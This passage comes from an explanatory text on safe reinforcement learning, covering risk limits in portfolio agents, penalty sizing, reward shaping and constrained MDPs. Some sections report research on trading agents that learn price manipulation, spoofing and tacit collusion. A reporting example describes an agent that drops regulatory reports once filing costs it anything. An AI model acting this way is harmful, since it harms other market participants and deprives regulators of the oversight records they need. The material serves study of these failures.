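| 2 | 8% | 50% |
| 3 | 6% | 79% |

More borrowing always raises the danger, but it raises growth only up to a leverage of L = 2 and lowers it beyond that. Safety and return are therefore anti-correlated below L = 2 and correlated above it. Growth is the same at L = 1 and L = 3, but the investor is over six times as likely to lose half their money at L = 3.

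An agent that overestimated the drift at 12% would choose L = 3, because growth would seem to peak at that leverage. No agent that knew the true drift would choose it. Cutting the mistaken agent's leverage to 2 would improve both safety and return.

An investor who maximises growth has a 50% chance of losing half at some point, so this strategy violates any limit on that chance below 50%. A 10% limit allows leverage of about 0.93 and growth of about 5.7%. The leverage allowed depends on the estimated drift. If the true drift were 4%, the same leverage would carry a 45% chance of losing half.

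These figures assume constant leverage. An investor who can vary it could keep half of the starting wealth in cash and invest the other half at L = 2. Total wealth would then never fall to half its starting value, and its long-run growth rate would still approach 8%, because the cash becomes a negligible share as the rest grows. This satisfies the constraint but gives little protection later, when a fortune built over decades could shrink almost to the original cash.

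### Limits on drawdown and tail losses

A drawdown limit can prevent this by measuring losses from the highest value so far. If V_t is the portfolio's value at time t, its drawdown is

D_t = 1 − V_t / (highest value up to time t)

The floor now rises with wealth. To obey the limit, the agent needs both the previous peak and the current value in its state.

*Learning Stock Trading Policies via Barycenter-Based Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a drawdown limit at every step. The method estimates each asset's gain pessimistically, as the recent average minus a multiple of the standard deviation. It uses these estimates to forecast the portfolio's next value and requires the forecast to stay within the limit. A crash worse than the pessimistic estimate can still push the actual drawdown past the limit.

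A designer can instead limit the probability of a large drawdown or the expected size of the largest one. *On Kelly Betting* (2017) gives the example of a repeated bet that gains 15% of the stake with probability 0.95 and loses 95% of it with probability 0.05. Growth is highest when the gambler stakes two-thirds of their wealth each time, but the expected maximum drawdown is then about 90%. Limiting it to 20% cuts the stake to about a tenth of wealth and log growth from about 4% per bet to 0.9%.

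Busseti, Ryu and Boyd (2016), in *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling*, limit the probability that wealth ever falls below a fraction α of its starting value to less than β. This constraint is hard to handle directly, so they replace it with a stricter one. If X is the factor by which wealth changes in one round, they require

E[X^(−λ)] ≤ 1, where λ = log β / log α

This makes the problem convex, so standard software can solve it efficiently. Any bet that satisfies the inequality also satisfies the original limit, but the inequality also rules out some bets that the limit would allow.

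The inequality also limits the chance of losses of every other size, since the probability of ever falling below a fraction x of starting wealth is less than x^λ. In the leverage example, the largest permitted λ is 4/L − 1. A 10% chance of losing half corresponds to λ = 3.32, which allows up to a 31% chance of losing 30% at some point. An investor who cannot tolerate a 30% loss needs a tighter limit.

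Value-at-risk (VaR) is a loss that a portfolio exceeds with no more than a stated probability, such as 5%. A VaR limit is therefore a chance constraint on the size of the loss, and it does not cap losses that are rare enough. Suppose a trader sells insurance against a market crash, earning $1 in 96% of periods and losing $20 in the other 4%. The trader loses money in fewer than 5% of periods, so the position meets a 5% VaR limit of zero. The trader could sell a thousand times as much insurance and still meet the limit, raising the expected profit per period from $0.16 to $160.

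A limit on conditional value at risk, here the average loss in the worst 5% of periods, does restrict the size of the position. Those periods are the 4% with a loss of $20 and another 1% with a gain of $1, so the average loss is (0.04 × 20 − 0.01 × 1)/0.05 = $15.80. Selling a thousand times as much insurance would raise the average loss to $15,800.

*Dynamic Portfolio Optimization under CVaR Constraints* (2026) places such a limit on the loss at the end of the investment period. It uses a standard formula in which Z is the loss, q is the share of worst cases and (Z − v)⁺ is the amount by which Z exceeds a threshold v, or zero if it does not:

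CVaR = min over v of { v + E[(Z − v)⁺]/q }

The formula connects this limit to a CMDP. For a fixed v, (Z − v)⁺ is a cost incurred at the end of the episode, and CVaR stays within a limit ℓ if the expected value of that cost is at most q(ℓ − v). The designer must search over both v and policies.

The period over which the limit applies also matters. A portfolio that loses 1% every day meets a daily loss limit of 2% but loses nearly 40% in fifty days. *Data-Driven Dynamic Portfolio Selection with Vine Copula Simulation and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a CVaR penalty from the reward in each period, and notes that this differs from controlling the CVaR of the total loss at the end.

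### A portfolio agent with an investment mandate

Institutional investors often limit what a fund may hold as well as what it may lose. In *Internalizing Investment Mandates*, Yıldız, Chatterji and colleagues (2026) trained agents to divide money among ten exchange-traded funds covering stocks, bonds and commodities. The mandate had six rules: a cap on concentration, minimum and maximum allocations for both stocks and bonds, and a minimum for commodities.

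The limits depended on whether a statistical model classed the market as a bull market, a bear market or a crisis. Stocks had to make up at least 40% of the portfolio in a bull market but at most 30% in a crisis, so no fixed allocation could meet both limits.

The researchers trained each agent five times on data from 2005 to 2020 and tested it on data from January 2021 to May 2026. The unconstrained agent's reward was the portfolio's daily gain. A second agent's reward included a penalty for breaking the mandate's rules. A third agent's training objective had a separate safety term, which estimated the probability that its chosen portfolio would satisfy the rules. The researchers also tested a simple procedure that starts from equal holdings and adjusts them to fit the mandate.

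| Method | Days in breach | Total gain | Average loss on worst 5% of days | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 96.2% | 115.7% | 3.08% | 32.2% |
| Penalty in the reward | 33.4% | 58.7% | 1.82% | 22.9% |
| Separate safety term | 4.8% | 39.8% | 1.67% | 25.4% |
| Simple rule | 0% | 58.1% | 1.69% | 21.1% |

The unconstrained agent gained the most, 76 percentage points more than the safety-term agent, though its total had a standard deviation of 54 points across training runs. The mandate cannot account for the whole difference between the two agents, because the simple rule never broke the mandate and still gained 18 points more than the safety-term agent.

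Stocks did well in the test period, which favoured agents that held more of them than the mandate allowed. In a long slump, agents that kept to the mandate could also earn higher returns. The tests also ignored trading costs, which would have reduced the unconstrained agents' returns most because they traded far more.

The safety term reduced breaches much more than the penalty did, but the comparison covers only one penalty weight, so it does not show how well a better-tuned penalty would have worked. Although the agent with the safety term had a low average breach rate, it broke the mandate on about a quarter of days during crises. Yıldız and colleagues attribute part of the crisis breaches to delays in detecting that the market had changed, and say that a real fund would still need a safety filter to block trades that break the mandate.

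### What a concave reward can express

A reward is concave in wealth, as the logarithm is, if each extra dollar adds less than the one before, so a loss takes away more reward than an equal gain adds. If the reward were wealth itself, more borrowing would always raise the expected reward in the leverage example, because expected wealth grows by 8L% a year. At L = 5, expected wealth grows by 40% a year while log growth is −10%. A few enormous fortunes keep the average high, but in almost every case the investor eventually loses nearly everything.

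Economists often use the reward W^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ), where W is final wealth and a higher ρ means more aversion to risk. The logarithm corresponds to ρ = 1. In the leverage example, the best constant leverage is 2/ρ, and the chance of ever losing half is

0.5^(2ρ − 1)

Setting ρ to about 2.16 gives leverage of 0.93 and a 10% chance of losing half, the same as the explicit limit. For a given ρ, this chance does not depend on the asset's drift or volatility, because the investor uses less leverage when the asset is more volatile or has a lower drift. One value of ρ therefore works for every asset of this kind, whereas the right penalty for low blood sugar differed between patients. Busseti and colleagues likewise interpret their λ as a measure of risk aversion.

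A concave reward can be enough to keep an investor's wealth above a limit if the investor cares only about their own wealth, knows the odds and can sell as the market falls. The reward no longer matches an explicit limit exactly if prices can jump, because wealth may fall far below the limit before the investor can sell.

A reward that is concave in the investor's wealth is also not enough to prevent unsafe behaviour when the constraint concerns something else. For example, a portfolio can break its mandate on a day when it makes money. A manager who shares in a fund's gains but not its losses might take risks that the fund's clients would refuse, even if the reward is concave in the manager's own pay.

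### Profitable misconduct

Suppose a trader holds a contract that pays $1 million for every $1 of a share's closing price. Just before the close, the trader buys enough shares to push the price up by 10 cents, losing $20,000 on those trades. The other party to the contract must then pay the trader $100,000 more, so the trader ends up $80,000 richer, whatever the price would otherwise have been.

This manipulation earns the trader a higher reward under any reward function that rises with the trader's wealth, however concave, because it leaves the trader better off in every outcome. As with the factory that dumped its waste in a river, the harm cannot be detected from any measure of the trader's own return.

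Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, tested whether an agent could learn to profit by moving a price. The agent traded one simulated asset over 21 steps and had to start and finish with no holdings. A trade twenty times as large moved the price only about 1.35 times as much, so a trader could push the price up with many small purchases and then sell everything at once.

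After 500 training episodes, the agent bought for twenty steps and sold at the last. In 1,000 test simulations, this strategy made a small but statistically significant profit at the two lower levels of volatility. At the highest level, which the researchers based on Microsoft shares, the profit was not significant. Both lower levels were less than a fifth of that level, so the result may not carry over to real markets.

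The reward also makes the result harder to interpret. As printed in the paper, it is the price times the quantity bought, minus a trading cost, so every purchase earns reward directly. The agent must end with no holdings, so it then has to sell. When the researchers reversed the sign of the first term, the agent sold first instead. It still had to learn trade sizes that made the round trip profitable, but the experiment does not clearly show that it discovered the manipulation by itself.

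In spoofing, another form of manipulation, a trader misleads others about supply or demand by placing orders and cancelling them before they go through. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) used reinforcement learning to model what encourages traders to spoof. Tsaknaki and colleagues note that a later version of that work gave the agent ready-made honest and manipulative actions, so all it had to learn was when manipulation is profitable.

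*Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) trained a trading agent that could not cancel orders. A spoofing detector found essentially no spoofing, and the most successful version lost money on only 5% of simulated market days. The agent made a profit without spoofing, but spoofing might have earned more. Honest traders also cancel orders when prices change, so banning cancellation to prevent spoofing also restricts honest trading.

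Several agents can also harm a market together even if none of them manipulates it alone. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated traders that observe an asset's true value and learn how much to buy or sell. The main experiments used two such traders, which did not communicate and each maximised its own profit. They earn more if both hold back, because heavy trading by both moves the price quickly towards the true value and leaves little profit.

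Across 1,000 simulations at each setting, the traders' average profit was between the competitive level and that of a perfect cartel. When profits were higher, liquidity was lower (trades moved the price more) and prices reflected the asset's true value less accurately.

Dou and colleagues identify two causes. When prices reveal enough about past trades, the agents learn to hold back. They also learn to trade heavily for a while after a large price move, which punishes any agent that breaks the pattern. When prices are too noisy for this, an agent that trades heavily sometimes makes a large loss by bad luck. It then avoids heavy trading and never learns that the loss was unusual. In the noisy case, each agent could earn more by trading more heavily, so the harm comes from a shared learning error rather than from agents successfully maximising their returns.

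Brown (2025) objects in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that collusion requires a secret agreement, which Dou and colleagues say is absent. This matters for the law, and Dou and colleagues agree that existing antitrust rules focus on communication and shared intent. But a safety constraint can limit the effect on other traders without settling whether the agents colluded. Applying such a constraint is the harder problem, because the effect depends on what all the agents do, and a firm usually controls and observes only its own agents.

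The simulations took between about 20 million and 50 billion trading periods to settle. At one period per second, this would take between eight months and nearly 1,600 years, so agents would probably have to do most of this learning in simulation. Some evidence suggests that the problem is not specific to this model. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) cites work by Cont and Xiong in which learning market makers, who quote prices to buyers and sellers, settled on a wider gap between the two prices than competition would produce. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that agents trained on similar data may share their errors, whereas the errors of independent traders tend to cancel out.

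### A reporting duty that does not affect profit

Some duties have no effect on profit. Suppose a firm must report every large trade to a regulator by the end of the day. The report does not change the price, and the agent's reward is the day's trading profit. Each missed report has a cost of 1.

Two policies that make the same trades have the same return, even if one always files reports and the other never does. Such policies differ in safety but have the same return, so the covariance between safety and return among them is zero. The problem is not tempting at any budget, but the policies tie for the highest return, so the agent might file every report, half of them or none.

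The firm's daily records could suggest a different relation between safety and return. Suppose the agent makes a large trade on half of all days, earning $100, and only small trades on the other days, earning $20. Only large trades require a report, and the agent files half of the required reports. The average profit is then $60, and the average cost, counting 1 for each missed report, is 0.25. The average of profit times cost is 0.25 × 100 = 25, so their covariance is 25 − 60 × 0.25 = 10. Safety and return are anti-correlated across days because the agent can miss reports only on days with large trades, even though missing one never adds to profit.

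Investment mandates resemble this duty in one respect. Yıldız and colleagues note that a fund's good performance cannot make up for a breach of its mandate.

Even a one-cent cost per report would break the tie, and the policy with the highest return would file no reports. The firm would save almost nothing, but the regulator would lose records it may need to detect manipulation.

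## When a penalty in the reward is enough

In the warehouse, driving on while a worker is in the aisle raises that episode's return from 8.1 to 9. A penalty of more than 1 for a collision would remove this advantage, because the collision happens on the first or second step and discounting leaves at least 90% of the penalty. The robot would then learn to wait, without a budget or a separate cost signal.

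In *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) describe a penalty for reaching unsafe states as a common way to make agents safe. Such a penalty is a form of reward shaping, which means changing the reward to guide the agent. But researchers also use "reward shaping" for a technique designed to leave the optimal policies unchanged.

### Shaping that keeps the same optimal policies

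Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied which changes to the reward preserve the optimal policy. In their method, called potential-based shaping, the designer chooses a function Φ, the potential, that assigns a number to every state. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over the first T steps, the discounted extra reward is

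Σ γ^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = Σ [ γ^(t+1) Φ(s_{t+1}) − γ^t Φ(s_t) ] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

The sum telescopes, so the potentials of all states between the first and last cancel. When there are infinitely many steps, with γ below 1 and Φ bounded, the last term shrinks to zero. This leaves −Φ(s_0), which depends only on where the agent starts, so every policy's expected return changes by the same amount and the policies' ranking stays the same.

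Suppose a designer assigns a potential of −5 to states close to a worker and 0 to all other states, with γ = 0.9. The robot loses 4.5 when it approaches the worker. If it leaves at the next step, it gains 5, which discounting reduces to 4.5, so the total is zero. The total is also zero if it stays longer before leaving.

When an episode ends, the shaping terms cancel only if the final state has a potential of zero. If a crash ends the episode and the crash state has a potential of −100, the agent never recovers that loss, so the shaping acts as an ordinary penalty.

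Ng and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the task, no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends their result by describing all the changes to the reward that preserve optimal policies in a given task.

Potential-based shaping can help an agent learn a safe policy faster if that policy already maximises return. It cannot help with safety in a tempting problem, where every policy that maximises return is unsafe, because shaping does not change which policies maximise return. A penalty can help because it may change which policy is best.

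### How large the penalty has to be

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma work out a penalty that is large enough. They call a state irrecoverable if it leads to an unsafe state whatever the agent does, much like a medical dead-end. A car is in such a state when it is too close to a pedestrian to stop in time.

The proof makes several assumptions. Transitions are not random, and every reward lies between r_min and r_max. An unsafe action leads to an unsafe state within H steps, and after a safe action the agent can always stay safe. Once the agent enters an unsafe state, it remains there and receives −C at every step.

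After an unsafe action, the agent can at best collect r_max for H steps before the penalties start, so its return is at most

[ r_max (1 − γ^H) − C γ^H ] / (1 − γ)

After a safe action, it can stay safe forever and collect at least r_min at each step, for a return of at least r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is therefore better whenever

r_max (1 − γ^H) − C γ^H < r_min

which rearranges to

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

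The table shows this threshold for rewards between 0 and 1.

| Discount factor | H = 10 | H = 100 | H = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.87 | about 37,600 | about 8 × 10²² |
| 0.99 | 0.11 | 1.73 | 151 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.65 |

The agent receives a penalty of C at every step after the failure, which is equivalent to a single penalty of C/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the threshold for this single penalty is about 11 when the delay H is 10 and 15,100 when H is 500. The threshold grows exponentially with the delay because discounting shrinks a distant penalty.

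The threshold also depends on the range of rewards. With γ = 0.99 and H = 10, a penalty of 0.2 is enough for rewards between 0 and 1. If a bonus later raises the maximum reward to 20, the guarantee requires a penalty of about 2.1. The insulin example had a similar difficulty, since the right penalty depended on how well safe treatment could work for each patient.

Thomas, Luo and Ma built the formula into an algorithm that estimates the reward range from experience. They tested it on four simulated robots that earn reward for moving forward, with H = 10 and γ = 0.99. The unsafe event is falling over for three of the robots and touching the ground with its head for the fourth. Either event ends the episode.

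The usual versions of some of these tasks also give the robot a bonus for every step it stays upright. Thomas, Luo and Ma removed this bonus so that the task reward would not already encode safety. Their algorithm earned returns similar to or higher than those of four safe reinforcement learning methods that do not learn a model of the environment, with a fraction of the safety violations. This is good evidence for using penalties in tasks where failure is quick and final, but some of the advantage may come from the learned model rather than the penalty.

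### Why a safe policy never pays the penalty

A penalty that makes an agent safe could also make it worse at its task. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) show when this does not happen. They consider tasks without random transitions, in which the agent must never fail and may start in any state from which it can avoid failure forever.

Raising the penalty for failure lowers the return of any policy that fails but doesn't affect policies that never fail. If failure always follows within a bounded time once it is unavoidable, a large enough finite penalty makes every failing policy worse than the best safe one. The agent then chooses the best safe policy, as it would under an explicit constraint.

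Any penalty above the threshold gives the same result, so in theory a designer who cannot calculate the threshold can choose a very large number. This is probably the strongest argument for penalties, but it applies only to a budget of zero. Massiani and colleagues show that it does not extend to constraints that allow some risk.

They illustrate the threshold with a robot on a shelf. The robot receives −1 per unit of time on the shelf and 0 once it reaches the far end. If it drives off the near end, it receives +1 per unit of time while it falls, and then it hits the ground and breaks. A reward received after time t counts e^(−t/τ) times its face value, so a larger τ means a more far-sighted agent. For a shelf of length 1 and a robot with speed 0.2, the penalty for breaking must exceed

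τ (2 − e^(−5/τ)) e^(T/τ) − τ

where T is the time the fall takes. With τ = 1, the threshold is about 4.4 when the fall takes 1 unit of time and about 295 when it takes 5.

Making the agent more far-sighted lowers the threshold only up to a point. For a fall of 1 unit, the threshold drops from about 59 at τ = 0.2 to 4.4 at τ = 1, then rises to 5.4 at τ = 10. A far-sighted agent gives more weight to the negative rewards on the way to the far end, which makes falling more attractive.

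Massiani and colleagues recommend penalising the earliest event that makes failure unavoidable. If the designer ends the episode and applies the penalty when the robot crosses the edge, T is 0 and a penalty of 1 is enough, however long the fall would have taken. This requires the designer to know where the edge is. In a complicated task, people may recognise a crash but not the moment when it became inevitable.

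The threshold also depends on the task reward. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that must stay within a range of distances from a planet, with γ = 0.6.

| Task reward | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 1 at the target distance with no radial speed, 0 otherwise | any positive amount |
| 1 near the target distance at any speed, 0 otherwise | about 111 |
| −1 at high speed, minus a cost for using the thruster | about 136 |

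The first reward gives the satellite nothing in states where failure is unavoidable, so the task reward already favours safety. The second also rewards a satellite that passes the target distance too fast to avoid failure. The third penalises some speeds that a safe satellite may need, which makes safe behaviour less attractive. The penalty therefore has to make up for flaws in the rest of the reward, and the designer may not know about them.

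The limit on the time to failure is also restrictive. Massiani and colleagues note that real systems usually fail within a bounded time, but many smooth mathematical models of physical systems have no such limit. Their theorem does not apply directly to those models.

### Accidents that no policy can rule out

When transitions are random, the agent may have no action that guarantees it can stay safe. A larger penalty then lowers the return of cautious policies too, since they occasionally fail.

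Thomas, Luo and Ma outline an extension to this case. Let p be the threshold above which a risk of failure is unacceptable, and let q be a lower bound on the chance that an unacceptable action leads to failure within H steps. A large penalty can satisfy their inequality only if qγ^H > p, so unacceptable actions must be clearly riskier than the threshold. But the paper also states that q is at most p, which would rule this out, so the extension does not seem to work as written.

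*ROSARL* takes a different approach to random transitions. It calls a policy safe if it makes the probability of an unsafe ending as low as possible, even if that probability is not zero. Episodes end either at a goal or in an unsafe state, and there is no discounting. The paper proves that the optimal policy is safe if the reward for entering an unsafe state is below the Minmax penalty,

min{ r_min, (r_min − r_max) D/Δ }

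D is the longest expected time to the end of an episode, over all starting states and all policies that are sure to finish. Δ is the smallest difference between two policies in their chance of a safe ending, measured for each pair in the state where they differ most. The definition of Δ must exclude pairs of equally safe policies, because they would make Δ zero and the formula meaningless.

For example, suppose a robot can take a one-step route with a 2% chance of an accident or a ten-step route with a 1% chance, and each step has a reward of −1. The long route takes nine more steps and prevents one accident per hundred trips, so it is better only if the penalty for an accident is above about 900. The formula gives 1 × 10/0.01 = 1,000. If the long route prevented only one accident per thousand trips, the penalty would have to be above about 9,000.

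*ROSARL* also claims that any penalty smaller than the formula's makes the optimal policy unsafe. This example contradicts that claim, since a penalty of 950 is already enough. The formula is better understood as a safe upper estimate.

An agent usually cannot calculate D or Δ, so the practical algorithm uses the agent's estimates of future return. It subtracts the highest estimate so far from the lowest and uses the result as the reward for entering an unsafe state, unless the agent has already received a lower reward. This calculation leaves out Δ. The paper argues that further accidents will lower the estimates and so increase the penalty, but it does not prove that the penalty will become large enough.

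The researchers first tried the algorithm in a small grid with one lava square. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 per step, and random moves replaced a quarter of the moves it chose. They also tested fixed rewards between −5 and 0 for entering the lava. Small penalties produced unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning, while the learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. The agent learned a larger penalty when its moves were more random, as the theory predicts.

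In the harder test, a simulated robot in Safety Gym had to reach a goal among obstacles. The researchers changed the task so that any collision ended the episode. They compared the Minmax penalty with ordinary reinforcement learning and with two constrained methods, Constrained Policy Optimization and one that uses a Lagrange multiplier. Although both constrained methods had a cost budget of zero, they learned risky policies that earned high returns but often crashed. The Minmax penalty greatly reduced the failure rate but earned a somewhat lower return.

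This result suggests that a separate cost signal is not always safer in practice. A budget only helps if the algorithm meets it, and these two algorithms did not. The change to the task also favoured the penalty, because the theory behind it requires unsafe states to end the episode.

### Harm that does not end the episode

In the original version of the Safety Gym task, the robot can pass through a hazard and continue for the rest of its 1,000 steps. *ROSARL* also reports a test on this version, with the learned penalty applied at every unsafe step. The method still had fewer violations during training than the methods it was compared with, but it struggled to earn reward while avoiding hazards.

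The lower number of violations is also weaker evidence for the penalty than it seems, because the two constrained methods had a budget of 25 in this test and so were allowed to enter hazards, while the penalty discouraged every entry.

An agent that survives an accident can keep earning reward, so a single penalty has to outweigh everything the agent might gain afterwards. Under the other assumptions of Thomas, Luo and Ma, the best return after an unsafe action is now r_max/(1 − γ) minus a one-off penalty P, discounted by at most γ^H. A safe action is better if

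P > (r_max − r_min) / [ (1 − γ) γ^H ]

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, the threshold is about 111. When failure ended all reward, the equivalent one-off penalty was about 11. Massiani and colleagues likewise say their theorem extends to failures the agent can survive, if the designer raises the penalty to account for later reward.

So penalties can still work in principle when harm does not end the episode. But an agent that harms a bystander can often keep earning reward, as in the warehouse, so a designer who relies on the accident to stop the reward would set the penalty too low.

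### When a larger penalty makes learning worse

The proofs describe the optimal policy, but training may never find it. Suppose a robot earns 1 for crossing a narrow bridge and 0 for staying put. A skilled robot never falls, so any penalty for falling leaves crossing as the best policy. An untrained robot falls on one attempt in ten, however, and its average return from crossing is

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × P

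With a penalty of 5, the expected reward for a crossing is 0.4, so the robot keeps crossing and can improve. With a penalty of 100, it is −9.1, and the robot may stop crossing before it learns to do so safely, which would keep it safe but leave its task undone.

Large penalties can also make it harder for a neural network to estimate returns. With γ = 0.99 and H = 500, the guarantee requires a value of about −15,100 in unsafe states, while safe returns lie between 0 and 100. A 1% error in an unsafe state's estimated value is therefore larger than the difference between the best and worst safe policies. If such errors spread to nearby safe states, they can hide the differences in return between safe policies.

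Massiani and colleagues therefore expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, even though their theory permits any larger one. They leave open whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety when a neural network represents the policy or its values. Their proof doesn't apply in that case, because changing the estimate for an unsafe state can also change the estimates for safe ones.

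When Thomas, Luo and Ma fixed the penalty C by hand, larger values reduced violations but slowed learning. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* reports a less favourable case in SafeLife, a set of grid tasks where agents should leave patterns unrelated to their goal undisturbed.

In the pattern-removal task, changing the penalty's weight made little difference while the weight was small. Once it passed about 0.35, performance fell quickly, and side effects dropped to nearly zero only after that. No weight in between gave both good performance and few side effects. In the harder task of creating patterns, every trained agent scored worse on a combined measure of reward, speed and side effects than an agent that did nothing.

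In the navigation task, larger penalties reduced side effects, but no agent reliably learned to walk through the robust patterns instead of the fragile ones. A safe route was available, so the agents probably failed because of a learning problem rather than because the penalty was too small. They had to learn which patterns were fragile, and a larger penalty gave them no extra information about that.

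The worst result for penalties comes from an older comparison, *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018). Agents learned to move a ball inside a box and to steer a spaceship between walls. Leaving the box or touching a wall ended the episode. One method subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the agent came close to a boundary, and another used a safety filter.

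With the penalty, many episodes still ended in a violation, and the spaceship never learned its task. Agents using the filter learned faster and never violated a constraint in ten training runs on each of four tasks. But the filter needed a model of how actions affect the distance to each boundary, which Dalal and colleagues trained beforehand on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task.

This comparison does not rule out that penalties can work. The researchers varied the width of the zone where the penalty applied but not the size of the penalty, which they matched to the scale of the task reward. The penalty may also have unintentionally encouraged the spaceship to crash. Each step near a wall subtracted 1,000 from the reward, while touching the wall ended the episode, so a ship that was slow to get away could lose less reward by crashing.

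Leaving the box or hitting a wall also kept the agent from earning any later reward, so a fully trained agent would probably have avoided both without a penalty. The violations therefore seem to come mostly from incomplete learning, which a better penalty might reduce but not eliminate.

More recent work tries to calculate the penalty instead of searching for it. Ni, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control*, consider agents that must reach a goal without breaking a constraint while using as little time or fuel as possible. Reaching the goal earns α, breaking the constraint costs λ and ends the episode, and the designer subtracts a multiple w of the time or fuel used. Without random noise, the optimal policy solves the constrained problem if

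λ > α and w < α/E

where E is the largest amount of time or fuel that a policy satisfying the constraints might use. Suppose α = 100, E = 50 and w = 1. A successful safe run then returns at least 50. A run that breaks the constraint returns less than zero, even if it reaches the goal at the same moment, because λ is above 100.

This guarantee needs only a modest penalty, but the agent gets no reward for getting closer to the goal, so it learns slowly. The designer also has to estimate E. Ni and colleagues address both problems by training on simpler versions of the task first. In simulations with several agents, the agents satisfied the constraints more often with this method's rewards than with the original or randomly weighted ones.

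### Accidents during training

Even a penalty of the right size does not prevent the first accident, because the agent has to experience the penalty, or learn about the danger in some other way, before it can avoid it. Dalal and colleagues point out that the agent has to violate the constraint often enough for the penalty to affect its estimates of earlier actions.

The number of crashes an agent needs before it learns to avoid them depends on the algorithm. Suppose a crash becomes unavoidable ten steps before it happens, and the agent updates each estimate once, as it acts, using only the immediate reward and its estimate for the next step. The first crash changes the estimate for the last action, the second changes the estimate for the action before it, and so on. The agent needs at least ten crashes before the penalty affects its estimate for the action that made the crash unavoidable.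 Increasing the penalty does not reduce that minimum.

An agent that predicts danger can learn from fewer accidents. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, Zhang and Guo (2022) train a classifier to estimate the probability that an action will eventually lead to an unsafe state. They subtract a multiple of this probability from the reward at every step, so the agent is penalised for risky actions before they lead to an accident. They also stop an episode early when the estimated risk is too high.

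Spreading the penalty over the approach to an accident also reduces the effect of discounting. Zhang and Guo derive a minimum penalty weight, assuming that the predicted risk rises steadily until the accident. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, an initial risk of zero and a risk threshold of 0.5, their formula gives a minimum weight of about 4 for an accident 10 steps away and 27 for one 500 steps away. This weight grows much more slowly with the delay than Thomas, Luo and Ma's penalty. However, the proof compares returns only up to the accident, and the classifier needs examples of danger to learn from. Zhang and Guo accept that an agent in an unknown environment will inevitably reach some unsafe states early in training.

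Thomas, Luo and Ma use a learned model to simulate a few steps ahead, so many of the accidents the agent learns from happen only in simulation. But the agent first acts at random in the real environment to collect data for the model, and it can have real accidents while doing so.

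## Safety budgets that no fixed penalty can guarantee

Suppose an agent chooses once between a risky action, with a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, and a safe action, with no reward and no cost. The budget limits expected cost to 0.3. If the agent takes the risky action with probability p, its expected return is 10p and its expected cost is p. The best policy within the budget therefore takes the risky action 30% of the time, for an expected return of 3.

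Now replace the budget with a penalty of λ per unit of cost. The penalised return is

10p − λp = (10 − λ)p

If λ is below 10, the agent always takes the risky action, and its cost is more than three times the budget. If λ is above 10, it always takes the safe action and earns no reward. At exactly 10, the penalised return is 0 however often the agent takes the risky action, so it has no reason to prefer a probability of 30% to any other.

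A large enough penalty works when the budget is zero, but with a budget of 0.3 the agent has to limit how often it takes the risky action instead of avoiding it entirely. The penalised return does not depend on the budget, so at a penalty of 10 the agent is indifferent between taking the risky action and avoiding it, whether the budget is 0.1 or 0.9.

### When a fixed penalty happens to work

A fixed penalty can work if some action uses exactly the budget. Suppose the agent also has a moderate action with a reward of 6 and a cost of 0.3. Any penalty between about 5.7 and 20 makes this action the best, and it stays within budget. But if the budget falls to 0.25, the best policy within it takes the moderate action five times out of six and the safe action otherwise, and again no penalty makes this mixture the only best policy.

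A fixed penalty can also work if the agent can vary its risk smoothly and each extra unit of risk adds less reward than the last. Suppose driving at speed v, between 0 and 1, has a return of v and a cost of v². With a budget of 0.25, the best speed is 0.5. A penalty of 1 produces that speed, because v − v² is highest there. But if the reward for speed later doubles, the same penalty leads to a speed of 1 and a cost of four times the budget.

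Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, gives the general reason for these failures. In an ordinary Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, some deterministic policy always maximises return. Subtracting a penalty from the reward produces another ordinary process, so some deterministic policy also maximises the penalised return. If only randomised policies solve the constrained problem, neither a penalty nor any other reward defined on the same states and actions can make them the only optimal ones.

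One possible response is to give up randomised policies. Szepesvári notes that it is hard to justify a website that chooses at random what each customer sees, and *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. In the original two-action problem, the best deterministic policy is to take the safe action, and any penalty above 10 makes the agent choose it.

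But penalties can still fail when randomness is banned. Suppose the moderate action has a reward of 2 instead of 6. It is still the best single action within a budget of 0.3, but no penalty selects it, because the risky action is better than it at penalties below about 11.4 and the safe action is better than it at penalties above about 6.7.

### The monitoring problem

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with several states, in which an agent moves between a base and two regions. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. The requirement for each region can be written as a cost of 1 for every step spent elsewhere, with a budget of two-thirds for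 the average cost.

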